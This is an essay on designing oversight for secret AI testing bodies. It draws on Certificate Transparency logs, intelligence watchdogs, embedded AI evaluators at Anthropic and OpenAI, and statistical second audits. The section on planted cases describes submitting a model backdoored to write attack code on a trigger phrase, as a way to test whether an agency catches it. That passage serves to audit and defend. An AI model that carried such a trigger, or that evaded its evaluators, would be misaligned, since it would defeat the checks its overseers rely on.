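Certificate Transparency was developed without witnesses and relies on having several log operators. Hardenize, a web security firm, points out that a certificate authority and two log operators could together produce a certificate that has valid receipts but appears in no public log. Fewer parties would be needed if the authority ran one of the logs, and a government might be able to compel all of them if they were in the same country. Google runs its own checks on the logs to catch such behaviour. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that tests whether the logs are available, are consistent and contain the certificates their operators promised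 to include. Engineers are also drafting a certificate format that would include co-signatures in the certificate itself.

### Symantec's false certificates

Chrome began requiring logging on 1 January 2015, at first only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. On 14 September 2015, an authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate of this kind for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) explained that Google discovered it in the logs and that it came from an internal test at Symantec.

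Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice to April 2009.

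Symantec found most of these certificates in its own second search, since authorities did not yet have to log ordinary certificates. But the logs held a few entries that Symantec could not explain away, which showed that its first report was incomplete. Outsiders could test an oversight body's account of its own mistakes in the same way, provided they can read some of the log entries.

Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate from 1 June 2016. In January 2017 a post to a public Mozilla discussion group identified more irregular certificates, and the investigation that followed revealed that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable for removing all trust in Symantec's old system by about October 2018. Symantec decided to sell the business.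 The standard leaves it to others to respond to a false certificate, and in this case browser makers used their power to shut an authority out.

### Broken promises and rising costs

Since then logging has become close to universal. Chrome requires it for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency* site. An authority could still issue an unlogged certificate to a customer who wanted privacy and did not need the certificate to work in browsers. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) removed most of that freedom by requiring authorities that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate, starting on 15 June 2026.

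The logs themselves have been less dependable. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes the difficulty of running logs at Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, and one test log failed when its database reached a size limit of 16 tebibytes. Several important logs, run by various operators, had missed the deadline for adding certificates. Browsers can stop trusting a log that misses the deadline, which disrupts everyone who depends on its receipts.

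A newer design, the static log, addresses both problems. The operator stores the tree as ordinary files, each holding 256 hashes or certificates, which are cheap to copy and serve. The operator also issues a receipt only after adding the certificate, so the receipt is no longer just a promise to add it within 24 hours. The first static log costs about $10,000 a year, according to the security newsletter Feisty Duck. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*, written by the operator of a monitor that refuses to support the new design, disputes the cost comparison and estimates that Let's Encrypt's old databases should have cost $200,000 a year at most.

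The change is well under way. By November 2025, Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators, according to DeBlasio (2025) in *Discussion*, who also proposed dropping the rule that every certificate needs a receipt from an old-style log. Let's Encrypt made its old logs read-only the following month and scheduled the last of them to close after February 2026. Almost half of the logs for certificates that expire in the first half of 2027 are static.

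The transition also caused failures. In December 2025 agwa.name reported that 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, mostly because the authorities had used logs that not every browser accepted yet. Google contributed to the problem by adding two of its own logs to Chrome 40 days late, after someone set a timer to 70 days instead of 30. Strict refusal can therefore harm honest sites, because their visitors see a security warning when the site's authority makes a clerical mistake.

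An oversight body would have few of these problems, because it might log only a few hundred entries a year. But it would have to keep them longer than certificate log operators, who can close a log once everything in it has expired, because a court might want to examine an AI review decades later. Copies held by others would help. Boneff (2026), in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, notes that Filippo Valsorda, who proposed the static design, has archived old certificate logs at the Internet Archive, where anyone can download them.

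### Software, encryption keys and cloud AI

Other services have adopted the same structure. The Go programming language has a public log of hashes for downloadable software packages. Go's tools check each new package against the log by default, so an attacker cannot quietly give one company a doctored version. Sigsum, a log for software publishers, accepts only signed hashes, so nobody can tell from the log what the software does. It relies on witnesses to prevent split views.

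Messaging services have a similar problem with encryption keys. If WhatsApp gave a user the wrong key for a friend, whoever held that key could read the messages. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage therefore keep logs of their users' keys that hide whose keys they are. Each user's phone can check the entry for its own account, and the infrastructure company Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's log.

Apple has extended the idea to cloud AI with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes a hash of every version of the server software in an append-only log. A phone sends its data only to a server that can prove, through its hardware, that it is running a logged version. Researchers can inspect the published software for anything that would store or leak users' requests. Apple can't run a special version for one customer without publishing its hash, because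 the phone would refuse to send data to it, though the log doesn't establish that the software is safe.

These cases show that a log can be useful even when most people cannot read its entries. But in each case, a person or device holds the matching content. The programmer has the package, the phone has its own key, and the researcher has Apple's software.

### If nobody can read the entries

Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates, the log entries are public, and site owners have a reason to check them. A secret AI oversight body that logged only cryptographic commitments would start with none of these advantages but could gain some of them.

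Refusing anything unlogged is easiest to imitate for decisions that other people rely on. A law could make an approval invalid without an inclusion proof, and a customer's software could check the proof before running the model. But this works only when someone is waiting for the document. If the body tests a model and buries a result it dislikes, nobody will ask for proof that the result was logged.

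Readable entries are harder to do without. Site owners have long asked to keep some domain names out of the logs, which attackers search for targets, and IETF's *Certificate Transparency* draft once included a method for redacting names. Google rejected every such scheme. It explained in its *Certificate Transparency* notes for developers that logs had uncovered problems at many authorities, some unknown to the authorities themselves, and that hidden names would put users at risk. If the logs had listed only random-looking strings, Google would have found nothing in its few minutes of searching in 2015.

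An oversight body could leave part of each entry readable. An entry might show a case number and a type, such as "threshold fixed", "test finished" or "decision made", followed by a commitment to the details. Outsiders could then see whether the threshold for a case was fixed before the result, whether every case ended in a decision, and how long each took. They would also notice if the body had logged 101 commitments to the pass mark for a single test. But an entry that appears two days after a company finishes a model suggests whose model it is. Publishing entries in monthly batches would obscure the timing, but the body could then rewrite anything it had not yet published.

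The tested companies have a reason to check the log. The body could give each developer the contents and random numbers for its own entries, so that a company that failed could confirm that the log contained the threshold it was told about. But a company that received a favour would have no reason to complain, and its rivals could not read the entry. To detect favours, the body would have to open the commitments to an inspector with no stake in the outcome.

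### Altered, false and missing entries

Even a perfect log proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the operator published the tree head, not that they were true. The false certificate for google.com, for example, was properly recorded in a sound log. An official who records a failing score of 66 as a pass would also get a valid inclusion proof for that false entry.

A log also shows only that an entry existed by a certain date. If officials approve a model on Monday, test it on Wednesday and enter both events on Friday with the test listed first, all the proofs will still be valid. Outsiders can narrow the gap by insisting that entries appear within hours of the event, but the log does not establish when the event took place.

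Omission is the most serious weakness, because a consistency proof covers only what went into the log. Numbering the cases helps if an official has to assign each number before the result is known, since an abandoned case then leaves a gap. Regular signatures help a little too, although an operator can still leave something out and sign on schedule. Laurie and colleagues require the operator of a log with no new entries to sign the existing tree again with a fresh timestamp, so that outsiders can distinguish a quiet period from a broken log.

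The best defence against omitted entries is a second record that the oversight body does not control. If a developer logged each model it submitted, and the body logged each model it received, an outsider could compare the two counts without reading any entry. The two sides could agree to omit the same model, but neither could hide an omission alone. One proposal for secret court surveillance orders similarly has judges, police and companies each publish cryptographic commitments. A second record would not reveal a test that the body's staff run by themselves and never write down, because nobody else would have logged it. To find such a test, someone would have to examine the computers and question the people who use them.

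## Giving cleared intermediaries access

A *cleared intermediary* is a person or office that may see the secrets and reports to people who may not. Its job is to find what a log leaves out. Intelligence agencies have worked with such intermediaries since the 1970s. Some stopped unlawful practices, but others knew about a practice for years and could not tell anyone.

### Designing the office

A designer must first decide who appoints the intermediary and who can dismiss it. If the minister in charge of an AI testing agency also picks its inspector, and can replace them after a harsh report, the inspector has a reason to be lenient. Long fixed terms and a rule that allows dismissal only for misconduct both help, though a hostile government can still leave the post empty.

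Inspectors can have different levels of access. An inspector with a legal right to any file can insist on seeing it, while one who can only request files depends on the agency's goodwill. Even an inspector with a legal right may have to rely on agency staff to look for the file and hand over what they find, unless the inspector's own staff can search the agency's systems directly.

A power to compel lets the intermediary go beyond reading files and summon witnesses, question them under oath, or demand records from a company that deals with the agency. This power matters most when officials kept no written record.

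The office also needs technical staff. A lawyer can confirm that an official signed an approval, but may not notice that the test software skipped half the questions.

The power to publish depends on who makes the final decision on redactions, and on whether the intermediary may say that it objected to them. Finally, the designer has to decide what happens when the agency refuses to cooperate. The intermediary might go to a judge, withhold an approval that the agency needs, or announce the refusal. Without any of these powers, it can only complain privately or resign.

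Seven offices that oversee intelligence and security work in the United States, Britain and Canada combine these choices in different ways.

| Office | Who appoints | Access | Publication | If the agency refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee | Senate leaders | Legal right, with subpoenas | The Senate can vote to publish over the president's objection | Cut funds, delay appointments |
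| Advisers (amici) to the US surveillance court | Presiding judges | Papers the judge considers relevant | None | Ask the judge |
| British special advocates | Attorney General | Secret evidence in one case | None | Ask the judge, who can stop the government relying on the evidence |
| British judicial commissioners | Prime minister, on the advice of senior judges and a minister | Legal right | Annual report, which the prime minister can cut | Refuse the warrant |
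| Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | Home Secretary | By custom | Reports that ministers must lay before Parliament | Criticise in public |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders | Legal right, except to cabinet secrets | Reports to Parliament, after redaction | Report to ministers and Parliament |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President, with the Senate's consent | Legal right | Must publish what is not classified | Complain to the agency's head |

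### The senators who knew about the phone records

The Senate committee has the widest powers in the table, and it used most of them in its best-known investigation. Its staff read more than six million pages of records on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. While they worked, CIA employees improperly searched computers the staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised. In December 2014, after months of argument over redactions, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, concluding that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about how brutal the interrogations were and how well they worked. President Obama had already ended the programme in 2009, but Congress put limits on interrogation into law in 2015.

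The same committee had less success with telephone records. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The court relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to an investigation. It accepted the government's argument that everyone's records were relevant because investigators might need to search them later.

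Two Democrats on the committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, learned of this in classified briefings and thought it was wrong. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to discover how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. The two senators wrote a similar letter to the Attorney General the next year. They could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before and afterwards offered him a chance to correct the answer. Wyden knew the answer was false but did not say so publicly.

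The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, so Wyden could have read out the details. But the Senate can discipline or expel a member who reveals classified information. Its rules allow disclosure if the committee votes for it and, should the president object, the full Senate agrees. That requires a majority, and the committee's leaders supported the programme. Other legislators had little information about it. The executive branch wrote a briefing for all members before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, but the House committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House.

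Wyden had warned outsiders that a secret interpretation existed, but they could not act on his warnings. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. In June the *Guardian* published one of the phone-record orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. In May 2015 an appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it the next month.

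The secret the senators had to keep was mainly a rule, the court's interpretation of one word. Publishing it would have told terrorists something about how the NSA worked, but it would also have let voters, companies and judges dispute the rule seven years earlier.

Private pressure may have worked once. Wyden and Udall said in 2013 that they had spent much of 2011 asking officials for evidence that a similar programme for email records was useful. They said that the officials had produced none and that the NSA had shut the programme down in 2011. The NSA gave operational reasons for the closure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the senators contributed.

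### Lawyers in closed courtrooms

The surveillance court normally hears only the government's side. In 2015 Congress told it to keep a list of outside advisers, usually lawyers with security clearances, and to appoint one whenever a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. Lawyers call such an adviser an *amicus*, short for *amicus curiae*, Latin for "friend of the court".

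Amici helped to change how the FBI searches messages that the NSA has collected from foreigners abroad. The FBI often searched these messages for Americans. Congress had just required it to record those searches, but the FBI's procedures did not separate them from searches for foreigners. In 2018, amici argued that this broke the law, and the court agreed. The government appealed and lost in July 2019. The FBI then began to record which searches concerned Americans, and to require a written reason before an agent read the contents.

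But an amicus sees only the cases that a judge chooses to share. No judge appointed one for the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. An inspector general later found serious errors in those applications.

British special advocates are barristers with security clearance who, at least in theory, represent a person in hearings that the person may not attend, for instance when the government wants to deport someone on secret evidence. In 2004 they helped free a Libyan man, known as M, whom the government had held for over a year without charge as a suspected terrorist. A tribunal found that the evidence did not justify detaining M. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision and said the case showed that special advocates could achieve justice in an imperfect system.

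Special advocates are more doubtful. Once they have read the secret evidence, they cannot discuss it with the client without permission, and the government learns of any request. If the evidence places the client at a meeting in Birmingham on a certain day, the advocate cannot ask the client where they were. When ministers proposed in 2011 to extend the system to civil claims, 57 special advocates replied that the procedure was inherently unfair, but Parliament approved the extension.

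An advocate for a company that an AI agency had rejected would face the same difficulty. If the advocate learned that the agency had done so because it suspected an employee, they could not ask the company about that person.

### British and Canadian watchdogs

Judicial commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, can refuse to approve a warrant, a power that the other offices in the table lack. Since 2018 most British interception warrants have needed a minister's signature and then a commissioner's approval. In 2019 the chief commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5, the domestic security service, had stored intercepted data unlawfully. He made further warrants conditional on improvements, and MI5 changed its systems because it needed the warrants to intercept calls.

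The same episode was a failure of oversight. Fulford found out because MI5 told him, and a tribunal later ruled that the unlawful storage had gone on since late 2014. Until MI5 disclosed the problem, commissioners had approved its warrants based on incorrect assurances.

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a single part-time lawyer with a high security clearance and no power to compel anyone. In 2015 David Anderson, then the reviewer, published a review of surveillance law after reading secret material and proposed that judges should authorise warrants. The government kept the minister's signature and added the judge's, which gave the commissioners their power. An earlier reviewer, Alex Carlile, had less influence. He criticised the police year after year for overusing a power to stop and search people without suspicion. They used it about 100,000 times in 2009–10, and none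 of those searches led to an arrest for terrorism. The government gave up the power only after losing at the European Court of Human Rights.

Canada's NSIRA has a larger staff and a legal right to see almost everything. In 2021 it published a review of how the country's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, revealed the names of Canadians to other departments. The Establishment had granted 99% of requests, but NSIRA found that 28% of them lacked sufficient justification. The Establishment accepted NSIRA's recommendations. But NSIRA complained that the Establishment delayed responding to its requests and would not let it search the files directly, which meant the Establishment chose which documents the reviewers saw.

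### A board without a quorum

Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency in 2007 to examine counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its best-known work is its January 2014 report on the phone records programme. After reviewing the classified evidence, the board could not identify one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A three-to-two majority also found the programme unlawful.

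In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democrats to resign, and dismissed them when they did not. One seat was already vacant, so this left only one member, the Republican Beth Williams. Without a quorum, the board could no longer vote to open an investigation or issue a report in its own name. It had also lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018, when vacancies went unfilled.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February 2025. The statute gives members six-year terms but does not say whether the president can remove them early. The government argued that the president could do so because the statute did not forbid it. LeBlanc and Felten replied that a board whose job is to criticise the executive cannot do it if the president can dismiss its members at will. Judge Reggie Walton agreed in May and ruled the dismissals unlawful. On 1 July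 an appeals court suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal, and by the end of 2025 neither member had returned. By then the Supreme Court had heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about whether Congress can protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal.

Foreign governments had relied on the board as well. When the European Commission decided in 2023 that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States, it cited the board's reviews as one of the safeguards. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, but judged it on the facts of 2023, when the board still had its members. A state that accepts another country's AI test results because a watchdog checks the testers would likewise risk relying on a watchdog that later loses its members.

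### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 AI companies began to create intermediaries of their own. *Embedded evaluators* work inside a company, see its unreleased models and internal data, and report to the public. Although they are outsiders to the company, they rely on evidence the public cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving outside auditors deep access because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes a scale of assurance that runs from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would withstand deliberate deception.

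Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise afterwards. Both companies also promised them freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters investigation of 13 October carried by BNN Bloomberg.

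Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person said that the information a company most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

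Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the demands lasted until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

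Evaluators had already published their own terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets out five:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No AI company owns them or has other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
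3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their money.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

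The third condition leaves room for dispute, because the letter does not specify who decides whether a passage contains intellectual property. The Forum also represents an interested party, since Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and bars anyone with a significant financial stake in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

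Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days after the Reuters story. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

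### What METR could and could not publish

METR's work on Anthropic illustrates this division of control. From August to October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It saw scores for unreleased models and internal training data and interviewed researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three.

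Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows outsiders what to ask about, as the index in a freedom-of-information case does, but it comes from METR rather than from the party that wants the secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

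METR still told the public things that Anthropic had not. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa notes that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

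In an earlier, blunter review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish far more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a good investigation from a bad one, and companies can hire friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. If they published more, other scientists would still have to trust them not to lie, but could interpret the evidence themselves. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also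 distinguishes having access from providing evidence.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they had less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

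Other critics doubt that better terms would be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself discloses. Apollo Research is more hopeful, but concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

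### What made agencies change

Only some of the intermediaries with access changed an agency's conduct. Wyden and Udall knew about the phone records programme for years but could not stop it. Anderson helped to rewrite British surveillance law, though he had no power to compel anyone.

The successes had more to do with whether the intermediary's findings reached someone who controlled something the agency needed. MI5 needed warrants, and the FBI needed the surveillance court to approve its search procedures every year. Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress had to vote on the phone records after the oversight board had published its report. Requiring renewal does not help if the person who grants it is content with the practice, as when the Home Secretary kept confirming the stop-and-search authorisations that Carlile criticised. Seven offices are too few to prove a rule,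 and most of the successes also had other causes, including Snowden's leak. But the pattern suggests that designers of oversight should decide who will act on an inspector's report before deciding how much the inspector may read.

By this standard METR has done more than vouch for Anthropic, since it contradicted the company in public. But METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, and Anthropic can train or release a model without METR's approval. A law could change that by requiring an evaluator's signature. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

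A legislature could make an AI testing agency's yearly budget conditional on the inspector's approval. It could appoint each inspector for a single long term and keep them in office until a successor arrives, so that a vacancy cannot close the office. The inspector's own engineers could search the agency's systems, and the inspector could publicly announce any refusal without asking permission.

But an inspector who approves a decision has a reason to defend it later, and the commissioners who approved MI5's warrants belonged to the same office that inspected how MI5 stored the results. It would be safer to have one person approve the agency's decisions and another, who has never approved any, examine them afterward.

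## Auditing the auditor

A *second audit* is an independent check of an auditor's work, usually by redoing a sample of it from the original evidence, which accountants call *re-performance*. An inspector who only read an AI testing agency's reports might catch a bad argument, but not an invented score. The US Justice Department's inspector general has used re-performance to check secret wiretap applications and has published the error counts.

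### How a second audit works

Suppose an agency reviewed 40 models last year, and an auditor with clearance has time to redo ten of the reviews.

1. The auditor obtains the full list of cases, preferably from an append-only log, because an agency that writes its own list can leave out the embarrassing ones.
2. The agency commits to the contents of all 40 files, so that it cannot improve a file after learning that the auditor wants it.
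3. The auditor draws ten cases at random. To show that neither side rigged the draw, each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and a public program turns the sum into ten case numbers.
4. The auditor redoes each review from the raw material, such as the model's recorded answers and the scoring program, and reaches a verdict before reading the agency's.
5. The auditor sorts the errors into classes defined beforehand, separating those that changed a decision from those that did not.
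6. The auditor publishes the size of the sample and the number of errors in each class.

Redoing the work is harder with AI models than with financial accounts. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference counts as an error. If nobody kept the model version that the agency tested, the auditor can rescore the old answers but cannot run the test again.

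### How many cases to check

With *N* cases, of which *k* are mishandled, a random sample of *n* has this chance of including at least one mishandled case:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only sound cases. If the agency mishandled four of its 40 cases and the auditor draws ten, there are about 848 million possible samples. About 254 million of them, or 30%, include none of the four mishandled cases, so the auditor has a 70% chance of finding at least one.

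| Cases sampled out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one, if 4 are mishandled | Chance of finding it, if only 1 is mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 13% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 15 | 86% | 38% |
| 21 | 96% | 53% |
| 38 | 100% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of four mishandled cases, the auditor needs to sample 21 cases, eleven more than planned. Larger agencies can be checked by sampling a smaller share of their cases. If 40 of 400 cases were mishandled, a sample of 28 would be enough.

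A clean sample is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the agency had mishandled nine of its 40 cases, a sample of ten would miss them all about one time in twenty. Small samples also give only a rough estimate of how common errors are. If two files out of ten are bad, the estimate is eight out of 40, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 20.

Random sampling is especially likely to miss a single corrupt approval, which may matter more than a dozen clerical errors. An auditor can add cases chosen for their risk, such as every model that scored just below the threshold and still passed. The auditor needs to report those results separately, because mixing them with the random sample would make the agency look worse than it is.

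The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every mishandled case in the sample. In the ten-case example, an auditor who recognises only half of them has a 42% chance of finding at least one, rather than 70%.

### Planted cases

If an agency's test cannot detect a dangerous ability, an auditor who repeats the test will miss it too. The auditor can instead use a planted case, submitting a model with a known flaw to see whether the agency finds it. The model might, for instance, write working attack code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

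*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that planted questions catch a company falsifying its answers. The formula can be adapted to an agency that mishandles a fraction *f* of its cases. If an auditor plants *p* cases and each has a chance *s* of passing as ordinary, the chance of catching at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *sf*)^*p*. For an agency that mishandles a tenth of its cases, ten planted cases that staff cannot recognise have a 65% chance of catching a failure. If staff recognise half the planted cases and take special care with them, the chance drops to 40%.

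Their paper also describes a case in which the subject of an audit could see what the auditor was looking for. According to a Reuters report it cites, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found before the regulators could see it.

Planted cases test an agency's competence better than its fairness. An agency that favours one company will probably still follow its rules when it reviews an unknown developer's model. A planted case could expose the favouritism only if it appeared to come from the favoured company.

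### The FBI's wiretap applications

When the FBI wants to wiretap an American as a suspected foreign agent, the surveillance court relies on the facts in the bureau's application, and the target is not there to dispute them. Since 2001 the FBI has required its agents to keep a "Woods File" of documents supporting every factual statement in the application. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form.

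In 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, finished reviewing the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page. His staff read more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses, he told the Senate in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019). Among other omissions, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had reported to it on his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. Horowitz found no evidence that the agents had misled the court on purpose, but he also received no satisfactory explanation. The department later concluded that at least two of the four applications lacked a sufficient legal basis. An FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the CIA and received probation, according to AP's *Ex-FBI lawyer given probation for Russia probe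 actions*.

A review of one notorious case could not show whether such errors were routine, so Horowitz's office examined 29 more applications from eight FBI field offices, which had filed over 700 in five years. It also examined the results of routine checks that the FBI and Justice Department lawyers were already making. It published early findings in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) and the full results in DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

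| Check | Applications | Method | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page review, 2019 | 4 | Documents from across the government, and interviews | 17 significant errors and omissions |
| Wider audit, 2020–21 | 29 | Compared each statement with the Woods File | 209 errors, 4 of them material, and 209 other statements without proper support in the file |
| Routine checks, 2014–19 | 42 | Warned the field office, which could gather evidence first | About 390 issues, none judged material |

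The FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found problems in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 in each. The routine checks had found fewer, about nine per application, partly because of the warning and partly because they accepted evidence from outside the file. Even nine problems per application should have caused alarm, but nobody at FBI headquarters had analysed the results as a whole.

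A *material* error is one that could influence the court's decision. The inspector general left the Justice Department to judge which errors were material, and the department decided that none of the 209 had undermined the case for a wiretap. The audited side was therefore assessing its own mistakes, though it was not always lenient. In 30 instances, department lawyers recorded an error after FBI field staff had denied there was one. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective", but the lawyers ruled it material.

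The published error rate depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Washington Examiner's *FBI review indicates Carter Page FISA was especially problematic* reports the FBI's estimate that the 29 FISA applications contained 6,771 factual statements. By that count, about 3% of the statements were wrong, but the department found errors in 27 of the 29 applications. An auditor should publish both figures, because otherwise the agency will cite only the more favorable one.

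The Page review and the wider audit were designed too differently to support the article's suggestion that the Page case was an outlier. The wider audit checked whether the statements in an application had support, but not whether the FBI had left anything out, and omissions were among the worst failings in the Page case. The 3% figure also can't be extended to the FBI as a whole, because the auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement, not at random.

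Still, the audit changed how the FBI and the department work. Within days of the first findings, the surveillance court demanded explanations. Department lawyers stopped telling field offices in advance which applications they would check, and began looking for omissions as well as errors. The FBI also searched for the Woods Files of more than 7,000 applications and told the court that it had accounted for them all. The inspector general found that at least 183 had been missing or incomplete, and that the FBI had counted files it had just put back together. Outsiders learned all this, including examples of the errors, without learning the name of any target among the 29.

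### Inspecting the accountants

Accounting firms have faced second audits for two decades. A listed American company pays an accounting firm to audit its books, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of the firm's audits. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, oversees the board.

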